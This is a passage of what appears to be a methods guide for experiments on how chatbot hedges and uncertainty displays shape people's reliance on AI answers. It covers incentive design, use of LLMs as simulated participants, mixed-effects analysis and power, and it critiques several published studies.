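Researchers can at least ask participants whether they used AI. Kim and colleagues let participants use any source, and one of the boxes they could tick was "Your own Internet search". A new study should add a separate box for other AI tools and tell participants that their answer won't affect their pay. Some may still not answer honestly. All the Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's survey denied using AI, including the five whom the researchers suspected of using it. One or two open questions would also give researchers some text to examine for signs of AI use.

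### Participants in 2023 and participants now

In September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, participants in the medical experiment reported using chatbots, on average, between "rarely" (once or twice a month) and "sometimes" (three or four times a month). Zhou and colleagues ran the capital-city game between September and November 2023. Their later paper on Rel-A.I. cites a 2024 survey in which over 40% of participants used chat models every day. The samples differ too much to measure how much chatbot use has grown, but someone recruited in 2026 has probably seen far more chatbot answers, hedged and unhedged, than someone recruited in 2023.

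It isn't obvious how this affects reliance. People who have often seen a chatbot hedge correct answers may have learned to ignore hedges, or they may have been misled by confident errors and become more suspicious of everything. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is dated, but it measures who wrote the answers, not how people respond to advice. The effect sizes from the 2023 experiments describe people who were fairly new to chatbots, and nobody has repeated any of those experiments since.

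Kim and colleagues used stored replies, so researchers could show the same text to new participants. They would need to recruit from a similar pool, because switching from Mechanical Turk to Prolific could easily produce differences that look like change over time. They would also need to rethink the no-AI group. In 2023 its members searched the internet on nearly every question, and a search today may show them an AI-written summary.

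### Language models as participants

If language models reacted to hedges as people do, researchers could test a new wording in minutes. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried using language models in place of people in the Rel-A.I. experiment on subject matter. The human benchmark was the 15 published reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three kinds of wording. The 50 players' individual choices were not public. The list matching phrases to questions was not public either, so the researchers had to reconstruct it.

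The researchers gave open models the 90 original questions, each with the opening words of a reply, and asked them whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Four small models made choices repeatedly. For a second set of models, the researchers recorded the probability of each choice and averaged it over both orders of the options. The table shows the average reliance rate over the five subjects for people, two models from the second set, and Phi 3.5 mini from the first.

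| | Confident | Moderate | Hedged | Mathematics minus law, confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 6.8 points |
| Mistral Small | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 53.4 points |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 93.4% | 93.3% | 77.0% | 9.0 points |

The models in the table reproduced the basic finding that confident wording attracts more reliance than hedged wording, but with a much smaller effect. Replacing confident wording with hedged wording lowered reliance by 77 points among people, compared with 32 for Mistral Small, 35 for Qwen and 16 for Phi. The smallest model in the study chose to look up every answer whatever the wording.

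The models were worse at reproducing differences between subjects. Among the larger models, Mistral Small had the smallest average error, at 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a second experiment with 50 people would differ from the first by about 3.5. Asking the models to play different kinds of people didn't solve the problem. It brought Phi's overall reliance rates closer to the human ones, but made its differences between subjects less accurate.

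The replication also exposed a weakness in the original design. In Rel-A.I., the agent introduced as a specialist in law always answered law questions, so nobody can tell whether players reacted to the label or to the questions. Wang and Hu showed the models every question under all five labels. Mistral Small relied on confident replies 13.3 points more often when the label matched the question, but the mathematics label by itself had no advantage over the law label. Researchers could run the same design with human players to find out whether people behave this way.

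This is one study of one task, and Wang and Hu disclose that AI research agents did much of the work. The human benchmark is weak, since only eight of the 30 differences between subjects were clearly distinguishable from chance. Wang and Hu tested no frontier models, and their largest model had 72 billion parameters. A stronger model might imitate people better, but it would also answer more questions correctly than the people it was meant to imitate.

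Simulated participants are still useful for finding mistakes before a study begins. They can reveal broken survey pages, questions that can be read two ways, or features that always vary together, as the labels and questions did in Rel-A.I. Researchers can also send AI agents through the survey to see whether the exclusion rules catch them. A small pilot with people gives better evidence for choosing between hedges and costs little, since each version of the capital-city game had only 25 players.

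## Setting pay and stakes

Participants in the medical experiment faced no penalty for wrong answers. Outside an experiment, someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug or repeats a false claim at work bears the consequences. Researchers often try to imitate these stakes by paying for right answers or deducting money for wrong ones. The sums influence both how carefully people check the AI and how carefully it makes sense to check.

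### How researchers pay participants

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI's help. It reports that 47 papers mention both base pay and a bonus, and 41 mention only base pay. The 41 is probably wrong, because the review also counts 83 papers with base pay in total, which leaves 36. Either way, about four in ten papers mention base pay but no reward for correct answers.

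Most bonuses depend on accuracy, but the payment rules differ. Many studies pay a few cents per right answer. In one study, anyone who scored above 65% received $5, which gives people who are sure to pass or sure to fail no reason to try harder. Brier scoring suits studies that ask participants for a probability. The payment falls with the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so people earn most on average by stating what they believe.

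Thirty-six of the papers describe using incentives for a particular purpose, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. Only 12 discuss what the incentives did to the results, and few justify the amounts. Kaur and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Decide what the incentives are for, such as fair pay, realistic stakes or careful reading.
2. Set the base pay using the minimum wage, the platform's recommendations, the difficulty of the task and a pilot study.
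3. Design the bonus, including its size, what it rewards and how performance turns into money.
4. Ask participants afterwards whether the pay was fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

The third step is the hardest in research on reliance. Kaur and colleagues apply the framework to a trip-planning study and consider paying extra for right answers when the AI is wrong. They reject the idea because it would encourage the behaviour the study was measuring. The bonus would also reward participants for doubting the AI too much. If a right answer earned twice as much when the AI was wrong, participants would earn the most on average by rejecting any yes/no advice that was less than two-thirds likely to be right. Paying the same for every right answer avoids this.

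### How the payoff changes when people should rely

Suppose that relying on a right answer earns *g* points, relying on a wrong one costs *l*, and looking the answer up earns nothing, as in the trivia game. Relying on an answer that is right with probability *p* is then worthwhile if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, which means

*p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Rely if the answer is more likely to be right than |
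|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 50% |
| +1 | −2 | 67% |
| +1 | −4 | 80% |
| +1 | −9 | 90% |

If a right answer earns one point, relying on a reply that is right 70% of the time earns 0.4 points on average when a wrong answer loses one point, and −0.5 points when it loses four. Relying on the reply is therefore a good choice under the first rule and overreliance under the second, even though the question and the hedge are the same. In the capital-city study, 53% of the 2023 models' confident answers and 32% of their hedged answers were right, so players should rely only on the confident answers under the first rule and on neither kind under the second. Researchers should choose a penalty that resembles the situation they want to study and report the accuracy above which relying on an answer gains points on average.

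In Rel-A.I., the scoring implied a threshold of 50%, but Zhou and colleagues told players that points did not affect their pay. They call the task "self-incentivized" and argue that a game keeps people engaged. That may be true, but players may not have adopted the threshold. A player who didn't care about points might choose to look the answer up because it seemed responsible and they never actually had to look anything up.

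If participants have to answer "yes" or "no" and can't look anything up or decline, they do best by giving the answer they think more likely, whatever the reward for a right answer or the penalty for a wrong one. A penalty may make them think harder, but it doesn't change how confident they need to be to choose an answer. Researchers who want higher stakes to make people more cautious therefore need to give them a way to be cautious, such as a search box or an "I don't know" button.

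### Why small bonuses rarely pay for checking

Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and raises the chance of getting it right from 65% to 85%, and that each right answer earns 25 cents. Checking then adds 0.20 × $0.25 = 5 cents on average, or $1.50 an hour. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible should skip the check and move on to the next study.

| Situation | Chance of a right answer, without and with checking | Time to check | Bonus | Checking earns per hour |
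|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65% → 85% | 2 minutes | $0.25 | $1.50 |
| Larger bonus | 65% → 85% | 2 minutes | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Quicker check | 65% → 85% | 15 seconds | $0.25 | $12.00 |
| More accurate AI | 95% → 98% | 2 minutes | $0.25 | $0.23 |

With eight questions, the larger bonus could cost up to $16 per person. Making checks quicker, for example by putting the relevant source one click away, is cheaper but makes the experiment less like situations where checking is slow. The last row shows that the same bonus gives people less incentive to check as the AI improves.

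Low bonuses can also hide the value of a good hedge. If unhedged answers are right 90% of the time, hedged ones are right 50% of the time, and a two-minute check raises either to 95%, then with a 25-cent bonus per correct answer, checking earns about $0.38 an hour for unhedged answers and $3.38 for hedged ones. The hedges correctly show where checking helps most, but even there it pays badly, so participants who ignore the hedges may still have understood them.

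Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of doing it well. When the task was harder, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. Overreliance also fell as the bonus rose. In a separate test, people gave up earnings to avoid effort, either by getting an AI's help on a harder task or by getting an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

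This is good evidence, because Vasconcelos et al. directly varied the effort and benefits of checking instead of assuming them, and overreliance changed as their account predicted. Their account also suggests that "I'm not sure" will reduce overreliance less by itself than with a link to a source, because the hedge gives people a reason to check and the link makes checking easier.

People also search for reasons other than money. In the medical experiment, people without AI searched on nearly every question, although their pay did not depend on accuracy. They may have been curious, or afraid that the researchers would reject careless work. People who had the AI's answer searched far less for the same pay, so the difference came from how much they thought a search would add.

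### Paying people to admit they don't know

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and saying "I don't know" is then often better than giving a wrong answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how AI advice and money affect this willingness. In five experiments, 3,132 people on Prolific were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix films, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, nearly always got wrong.

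Participants in the first three AI groups below and in Experiment 3 could ask for advice. In Experiment 4, advice appeared automatically. The "stakes" rows are for participants who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The others received the same pay whatever they answered.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
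|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 2 (812), no stakes | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2, stakes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 (843), no stakes | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3, stakes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4 (853), no stakes | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4, stakes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

When AI advice was available, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they got far fewer questions right. Without stakes, they seem to have copied nearly everything. From Experiment 1b onwards, the advice came from 18 stored replies. One gave an answer that the researchers accept as right (a green turtle), and another came close (white football shirts with dark blue trim, where "white" is acceptable). Someone who copied a random reply to every question would therefore score between about 6%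 and 11%, and the AI groups without stakes scored between 7.2% and 10.5%.

Only Experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With stakes, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

With stakes, the AI groups asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Experiment 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Experiment 3. They also got more questions right in all three experiments that tested stakes. They declined about six percentage points more in Experiments 3 and 4, but still much less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more, and that AI advice would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the second prediction, because declining rose by similar amounts with and without AI.

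For people without AI, stakes raised the share of right answers only in Experiment 2. (In one sentence about Experiment 4, the paper reports that incentives helped when AI was unavailable, but in the data they helped when it was available.) The share of right answers misses a benefit of stakes because it treats declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. In Experiment 3, people without AI answered 40.5% of questions wrongly without stakes and 32.4% with them. They got about as many right, but replaced some wrong answers with "I don't know", as a penalty is meant to encourage.

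In Experiment 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment rule once and asked for a confidence rating after each answer. In Experiment 3, they repeated the rule with every question and dropped the ratings. Without AI or stakes, people declined to answer 17.3% of the time in Experiment 2 and 31.7% in Experiment 3. The researchers suspect that asking for confidence encouraged guessing. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign who gave ratings, so the two samples may have differed in other ways.

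Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who believes the advice is 76% likely to be right should answer, because the payment rule makes answering worthwhile above 50%. Their mistake was to believe the AI, and this experiment can't show whether believing it is unreasonable for the questions people usually ask. The AI did lead people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right, since those without AI scored nearly three times as high.

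This false confidence also explains why the bonus was a weaker incentive than it looks. Suppose a one-minute search finds the right answer 90% of the time, and a right answer pays 20 cents more than a wrong one. Someone who thinks the AI is 76% likely to be right expects to gain 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 cents by searching, or $1.68 an hour. If the AI is really right 10% of the time, the expected gain is 16 cents, or $9.60 an hour. Believable hedges on the wrong answers might therefore have made the same stakes much more effective, but the researchers' AI never hedged.

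The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, though some of those probably came from people who weren't trying and would have copied the AI's answer if they had seen one. They also didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere. In July 2026, they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly except on the hardest question. An AI that is almost always wrong is useful for studying deference, but much less useful for estimating how often today's assistants mislead people.

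### Rewards combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants in their three experiments answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little thought. Most could consult GPT-4o inside the survey. The researchers secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

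In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8% right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% right when it was set to answer incorrectly, although they consulted it on only about half the questions. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its incorrect ones. Average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without it, even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

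The third experiment tested incentives on 450 people from Prolific. One group earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The control group got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone answered one question without AI, at a random point in the experiment.

| | Control | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
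| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice, if they asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, if they asked | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People with the bonus and feedback followed more good advice and much less bad advice. Applying the signal detection formulas to the last two rows gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of 0.31 for the control group and 1.22 for the bonus and feedback group, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice they asked for, and they were far less accurate with a wrong AI than with no AI.

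Shaw and Nave's experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus, because they combined it with feedback as one intervention. People learned from the feedback that the AI made mistakes, which probably made them more careful on the next question. Shaw and Nave don't claim to separate the two effects. A researcher could do so by randomly assigning people to get the bonus, the feedback, both or neither. Separating them matters for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory, where people rarely get such feedback.

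### When pressure doesn't help

Higher stakes can also fail to improve decisions, as Haduong and Smith found in a study of fake hotel reviews. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid $0.50 for each correct decision. The second also deducted $0.80 for each wrong one. The third paid the $0.50 only if the participant decided within 30 seconds.

The penalty made participants worse at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had expected it to improve reliance. RSR fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation of the AI's advice and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. The time limit harmed reliance more, even though people usually finished within it. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a limit, which suggests that they rushed.

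The task itself probably explains much of this. People tell real hotel reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, so trying harder helps little, and someone anxious about losing 80 cents may defer to the AI because it feels safer. Questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test reward extra thought. On the film questions, people could do better by ignoring the AI because it was almost always wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same scepticism would have cost them money. A bonus therefore improves reliance only if participants can turn effort into better answers, by thinking, searching or drawing on what they know.

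Time limits had a similar effect in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, where some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. Without AI, these participants got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for those with unlimited time. They did not consult the AI more often (49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9%), perhaps because typing a question and reading the reply also take time.

### What money cannot reproduce

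Marcoccia and colleagues let participants gain or lose at most 60 cents, and acknowledge that larger or reputational stakes might change the results. Paying more solves only part of the problem. Unlike the loss of a large bonus, harm to health may appear years later, and money can't fully make up for it. Someone worried about a lump may also want reassurance as much as accuracy, and may accept a comforting answer they would have checked if it were about a stranger.

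Stakes at work depend on who gets the blame. Suppose an employee gains 1 for a right decision and loses 1 for following wrong advice, but loses 3 for overruling right advice, because they alone are blamed for that mistake. If the advice on a yes/no question has probability *p* of being right, the expected value is 2*p* − 1 for following it and 1 − 4*p* for overruling it, so the employee should follow the advice whenever *p* is above one-third. An experiment that pays equally for every right answer would underestimate how often this person defers to an AI. Researchers can build these uneven payoffs into a bonus, which imitates the pattern of consequences but can't match their size.

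Researchers can also create consequences other than money. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which making people accountable for their accuracy reduced errors caused by relying on automated aids. In a study of hedges, researchers could tell a random half of participants that they will have to explain their decisions to someone afterwards. Asking about decisions participants actually face would raise the stakes further, but researchers couldn't then plant errors in the AI's answers, because a wrong answer could do real harm.

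There is little evidence from people with real responsibilities. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey by Gazit and colleagues in which managers under pressure of responsibility relied on AI less appropriately, but the managers only reported what they would do. It would be a mistake to assume that people always take more care when more depends on the answer.

### Limits on penalties

Penalties for wrong answers can push pay below a fair wage. In the film experiments, base pay was £0.30 (about 40 cents), and a person who got all six questions wrong would lose 60 cents. Based on the published shares of right and wrong answers, the average participant with stakes lost 3 to 7 cents without AI and 36 to 39 cents with it. Unless the researchers set a minimum payment, which they don't report, many people in the AI groups lost most of their base pay.

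Those losses came from advice that the researchers knew was wrong. People can consent to a game in which they may lose money, but they can't weigh the risk properly if they don't know the study is set up to mislead them. Random assignment also decided who faced that risk. Telling participants beforehand that the AI may be wrong makes the rules fairer, but it may make them more suspicious than they would be of a normal chatbot. If researchers can't warn participants, they should explain the deception afterwards and pay everyone in the penalty groups at least what the best-paid group earned on average.

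Haduong and Smith limited the harm by guaranteeing $20 an hour and topping up anyone whose losses took them below it. Average pay, including bonuses, was $33 an hour. A simpler option is to give people a bonus at the start and deduct losses only from that, leaving base pay untouched. Haduong and Smith cite studies of risk which suggest that people respond more strongly to losing money than to failing to earn it, so smaller bonuses may be enough when presented this way. However, a guaranteed minimum weakens the penalty for people who have already fallen to it, because further mistakes don't reduce their pay.

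Penalties can harm participants, and Kaur and colleagues warn that harsh ones may also discourage people from taking part. Uneven dropout would bias the comparison between groups, as uneven exclusions do, so researchers should report it. They should also check before the experiment starts that everyone understands the payment rule, and pay what they promised. Kaur and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone. Nobody lost money, but participants who hear about such tricks may stop believing what researchers tell them about the stakes in later studies.

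## Analysing the data and judging a published study

In every experiment on hedges, researchers sample both the people who might use an AI and the questions those people might ask. Readers usually check only the number of people. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues had 404 participants but only eight questions, and most people want to know about hedges on more than those eight medical facts.

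A hedge may affect reliance a lot on one question and hardly at all on another. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but" before an answer about shingles may remember something about shingles and ignore the hedge. The same person may know nothing about the side effects of Ocella and so rely on the hedge there. If the eight questions happen to include many like the one about Ocella, the hedge's average effect will look large. Recruiting more people to answer the same eight questions will only measure that unusual average more precisely.

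According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herb Clark later brought it to prominence. Clark's 1973 article covered language experiments in which researchers tested whether a result would hold for other people but not for other words. In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni argues that psychologists still rarely treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as samples, and that this can greatly increase the number of false positives. One of his examples, which *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* also describes, is a 2014 replication of the finding that people who describe a criminal's appearance are worse at recognising him later. The replication found a similar effect, but Yarkoni argues that this doesn't show the effect is general, because it could depend on the materials.

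Ignoring the problem can be fine when the tested questions are the only ones of interest, as when a company wants to know how a hedge affects ten questions that its assistant receives constantly. But it is a mistake to test a few questions and then describe the result as the effect of hedges in general.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

Researchers usually analyse these experiments with a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect while allowing for differences between people and between questions. A random intercept for questions lets each question have its own level of agreement. For example, people might agree with the AI's answer about shingles 90% of the time and its answer about Ocella 60% of the time, whether or not it hedges. A random slope for questions also lets the hedge's effect differ between questions, so agreement might fall by two percentage points on shingles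 and 20 on Ocella.

A model with intercepts but no slopes assumes that the hedge has roughly the same effect on every question. If that is false, the model treats extra answers to the same questions as evidence about questions in general, and its margins of error are too small. Kim and colleagues used intercepts only, for both people and questions, so their significance tests support conclusions about other people answering the same eight questions but provide much weaker evidence about other questions.

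Models with random slopes need a lot of data, and even simpler models can fail. In the impersonal group of the medical experiment, 50 of the 94 people never clicked a link and 17 clicked one on every question. The model with random intercepts didn't fit these data properly, so the researchers compared click rates without accounting for differences between people or questions (33.0% with the hedge, 32.4% without). That treats 752 answers from 94 people as if they came from 752 people. It did little harm here because there was almost no difference to exaggerate.

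When a model with random slopes won't fit, researchers can calculate the hedge's effect on each question and treat those effects as the data. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* describes a similar older practice of running one analysis across participants and another across items. Eight questions give a sample of only eight effects, but that accurately reflects how much the experiment can show about other questions. Even when the model does fit, researchers should publish the effect for each question so that readers can see whether one or two questions produced the whole result.

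### How many questions are enough

Suppose a hedge's true effect on agreement varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If researchers pick eight questions at random, the average effect on those eight will estimate the average across all such questions with a standard error of 10 ÷ √8 = 3.5 points, even if a million people take part. With 40 questions, the standard error falls to 10 ÷ √40 = 1.6 points.

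First-person hedges lowered agreement by about six points in the medical experiment. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, a study with eight questions would have a 95% margin of error of about eight points, so researchers couldn't tell a six-point effect from no effect on questions in general. With 40 questions, the margin would be about three points. The 10-point figure is an assumption, and a study that finds much less variation can use fewer questions.

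Real experiments also have a limited number of people. The next table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the hedge's effect when researchers compare a hedged group with an unhedged one. In both groups, about 75% of answers agree with the AI, and a fifth of the variation in answers comes from stable differences between people. Everyone answers eight questions, but in the last column researchers draw each person's eight from a pool of 40.

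| People per group | Same eight questions for everyone | Eight questions each from a pool of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Using the larger pool with 50 people per group is about as good as using eight questions with 100 people per group, and nobody has to answer more questions. Researchers have to write and check more questions, but that is often cheaper than paying the extra participants. Other fields already do this. In *AffectCity* (2026), a study of how people react to building facades, 85 participants each rated 15 of the 86 facades, and every facade received at least 12 ratings.

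### Power analysis

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Before the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 90 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). The calculation was for a test that compares one number per person, so it did not depend on the number of questions. *Power contours* (2019) points out that when an experiment samples both people and stimuli, the number of stimuli and the variation among them limit its power, however many people take part.

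*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people who each respond to 40 words. This figure doesn't apply directly to the medical experiment, where each response was a yes/no answer about a drug. The no-hedge group in that experiment gave 832 answers to eight questions.

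Simulation is a better guide to sample size than any rule of thumb. Researchers generate data in which people, questions and the hedge's effect vary by plausible amounts, run the planned analysis, and record whether it detects the effect. They repeat this about a thousand times for each combination of numbers of people and questions. The hardest part is choosing the effect size. Small pilot studies often overestimate effects, so it is safer to use the smallest effect that would change someone's decision about whether to add the hedge.

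### Too many outcomes

Kim and colleagues pre-registered a hypothesis for each of 13 outcomes, from agreement to how human the system seemed. With several comparisons for most outcomes, they planned more than 50 tests. If hedges and access to the AI changed nothing, two or three tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level. Many more were, so chance can't explain the overall pattern, but it could explain a single result that was barely significant. The drop in agreement when the AI used first-person hedges was significant at the 5% level, and the gain in accuracy at the 1% level, so the accuracy result is better supported.

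Pre-registration doesn't solve this problem by itself, because researchers can register 50 tests as easily as one. It mainly helps by letting readers compare the plan with the paper. Kim and colleagues disclose one departure from their plan, which was to calculate agreement for the no-AI group as well. A stronger plan would also name one primary outcome, specify the comparison that tests it, and correct the remaining tests for multiple comparisons.

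### Comparing groups or comparing replies

If an AI hedges only some of its replies, researchers can compare people who saw hedges with people who never did, or compare hedged with unhedged replies within the group that saw hedges. The within-group comparison is usually more precise, but it also includes any effect the hedges have on how convincing the unhedged replies seem.

To find out which of two wordings works better, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. It isn't enough that one effect is significant and the other is not. In the medical experiment, agreement fell significantly within the group that saw impersonal hedges but not within the group that saw first-person ones. The researchers fitted a separate model to each group, so neither model tests whether the two drops differ.

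### Judging a study from start to finish

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a May 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of Minnesota, is a good study to practise on because it reports its design and results in detail. The researchers randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48. Everyone answered the same eight yes/no medical questions and saw stored replies from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, with the same content in every group. Only the display of uncertainty differed:

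- The baseline group saw no uncertainty information.
- The word-level group saw words shaded red, and darker shading meant that the model had given the word a lower probability.
- The step-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score.
- The answer-level group saw a bar with one score for the whole reply.

The researchers logged when participants clicked the AI's links and when they searched in a Google panel built into the page. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the baseline.

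| | Baseline | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Right final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Link clicks | 55.7% | no significant change | 31.8%* | no significant change |
| Web searches | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7%* | no significant change |

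None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

**Trial format.** Participants saw the AI's reply immediately and answered only once, and there was no group without AI. This design is enough to compare displays, but not to support a claim about how much people rely on the AI.

**Measures.** The paper reports agreement with right and wrong replies separately. Word-level shading raised agreement from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so people agreed more often without getting better at telling right replies from wrong ones. The results table gives somewhat different figures for the same groups, with rises of six points for right replies and 11 for wrong ones. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which matters for judging whether the shading did more harm than good.

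The study benefits from logging clicks and searches, but the click figures are hard to interpret. The researchers describe them as the share of questions on which people clicked, yet one published interval runs from 67.0% to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share. The figures may be average numbers of clicks, in which case a few people who clicked a lot could strongly affect them. The logs also miss searches in other browser tabs. People in the baseline group reported searching the internet on about 53% of questions, well above the logged figure.

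One participant said they hadn't verified anything because the AI seemed to summarise all the key information, which supports the researchers' view that the diagram took the place of outside checking. But the diagram was also the most complicated display, so people may have spent their time on it instead of the links.

**Questions.** The second study used the same eight questions as Kim and colleagues. Together the two studies tested 596 people but only eight questions, so the second provides no evidence about other questions. The AI was again wrong on four of the eight, so any comparison between right and wrong replies depends on four questions of each kind.

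The uncertainty scores displayed for whole answers were informative. The four wrong answers had scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who rejected every answer marked above 50% would have caught three of the four errors. People who saw these scores still agreed with wrong answers more than half the time. The researchers suspect that the AI's overconfidence may explain why uncertainty information didn't improve accuracy, but that doesn't fit these scores well. Some participants said they didn't understand how the system calculated its certainty, which seems a more likely reason for ignoring the scores.

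The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word-level shading came from the probabilities the model gave to each word, while the other scores came from asking the model how sure it was. One display was a heatmap, one a diagram and one a bar. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method and format, and that forcing them to match would be unrealistic. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to compare three designs that a product might use, but it doesn't help to show that the level of detail caused the results. Word probabilities partly reflect how predictable a word is, and a mostly unshaded reply may look as though it has been approved.

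The researchers recruited 275 US residents through Prolific and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. Participants needed a degree, some experience with language models and basic familiarity with data analysis, and could not work in medical jobs. More than half used language models daily. Many commented that they already knew AI makes mistakes, so the displays may have been less informative for them than for the general public. The paper doesn't report how many participants each group lost.

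**Pay.** Participants earned $12 an hour and took about 24 minutes on average. The paper mentions no bonus for right answers, so participants had little to gain by checking. The share who checked is therefore a poor guide to how often patients would check when the symptoms were their own, but this affects the comparison between groups less.

**Analysis.** The researchers used random intercepts for people and questions but no random slopes, explaining that slopes are hard to estimate with yes/no outcomes and only eight answers per person. That is a good reason to leave out slopes for people, but the important slope here is the one for questions. Each question had 48 answers in every group, so the researchers could at least have reported each display's effect on each question. If those effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier calculation, variation between questions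 alone gives the 5.6-point rise in agreement a standard error of 3.5 points, and the rise could easily disappear with eight different questions.

The study was also small for the effect it found. In their power analysis, the researchers assumed that a display would double the odds of agreement (the share who agree divided by the share who don't). That would raise agreement from 67.4% to about 80%, more than twice the rise they observed. They also assumed that differences between people account for a fifth of the variation in answers. On that assumption, the 384 answers in each group are worth about 160 independent ones, and the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true rise of 5.6 points. When studies this small find a significant effect, they tend to exaggerate it.

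The researchers measured ten outcomes for each question and compared three displays with the baseline, which makes 30 tests, not counting any others. Six were significant, compared with one or two expected by chance. The researchers call these analyses confirmatory but mention no pre-registration, so readers can't check which outcomes and comparisons they chose in advance. They report correcting for multiple tests only in an exploratory comparison of confidence ratings.

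The increase in agreement is therefore the weaker finding, since it rests on one test that the paper reports only as *p* ≤ .05. The reduction in checking is better supported, because clicks and searches both fell and people who saw the diagram also reported relying on the AI more often (74.3% of questions compared with 67.5%).

At most, the design supports a claim like "Among US graduates on Prolific who answered these eight hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong half the time, a diagram with uncertainty scores for each reasoning step reduced the use of links and web search, and red shading on uncertain words may have slightly increased agreement with the AI."

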